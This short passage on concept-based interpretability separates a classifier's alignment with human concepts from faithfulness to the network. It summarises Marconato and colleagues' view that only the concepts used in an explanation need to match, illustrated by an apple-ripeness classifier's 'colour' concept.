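Alignment with a person's concepts is also separate from faithfulness to the network. An accurate account of a classifier may use concepts that nobody recognises, so a concept's downstream effect doesn't show that it is aligned.

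Marconato and colleagues do not require perfect alignment. People often understand each other even though they use words slightly differently, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation need to be aligned. If a classifier judges whether apples are ripe, its "colour" concept has to match a person's idea of red, but it need not match their idea of blue.
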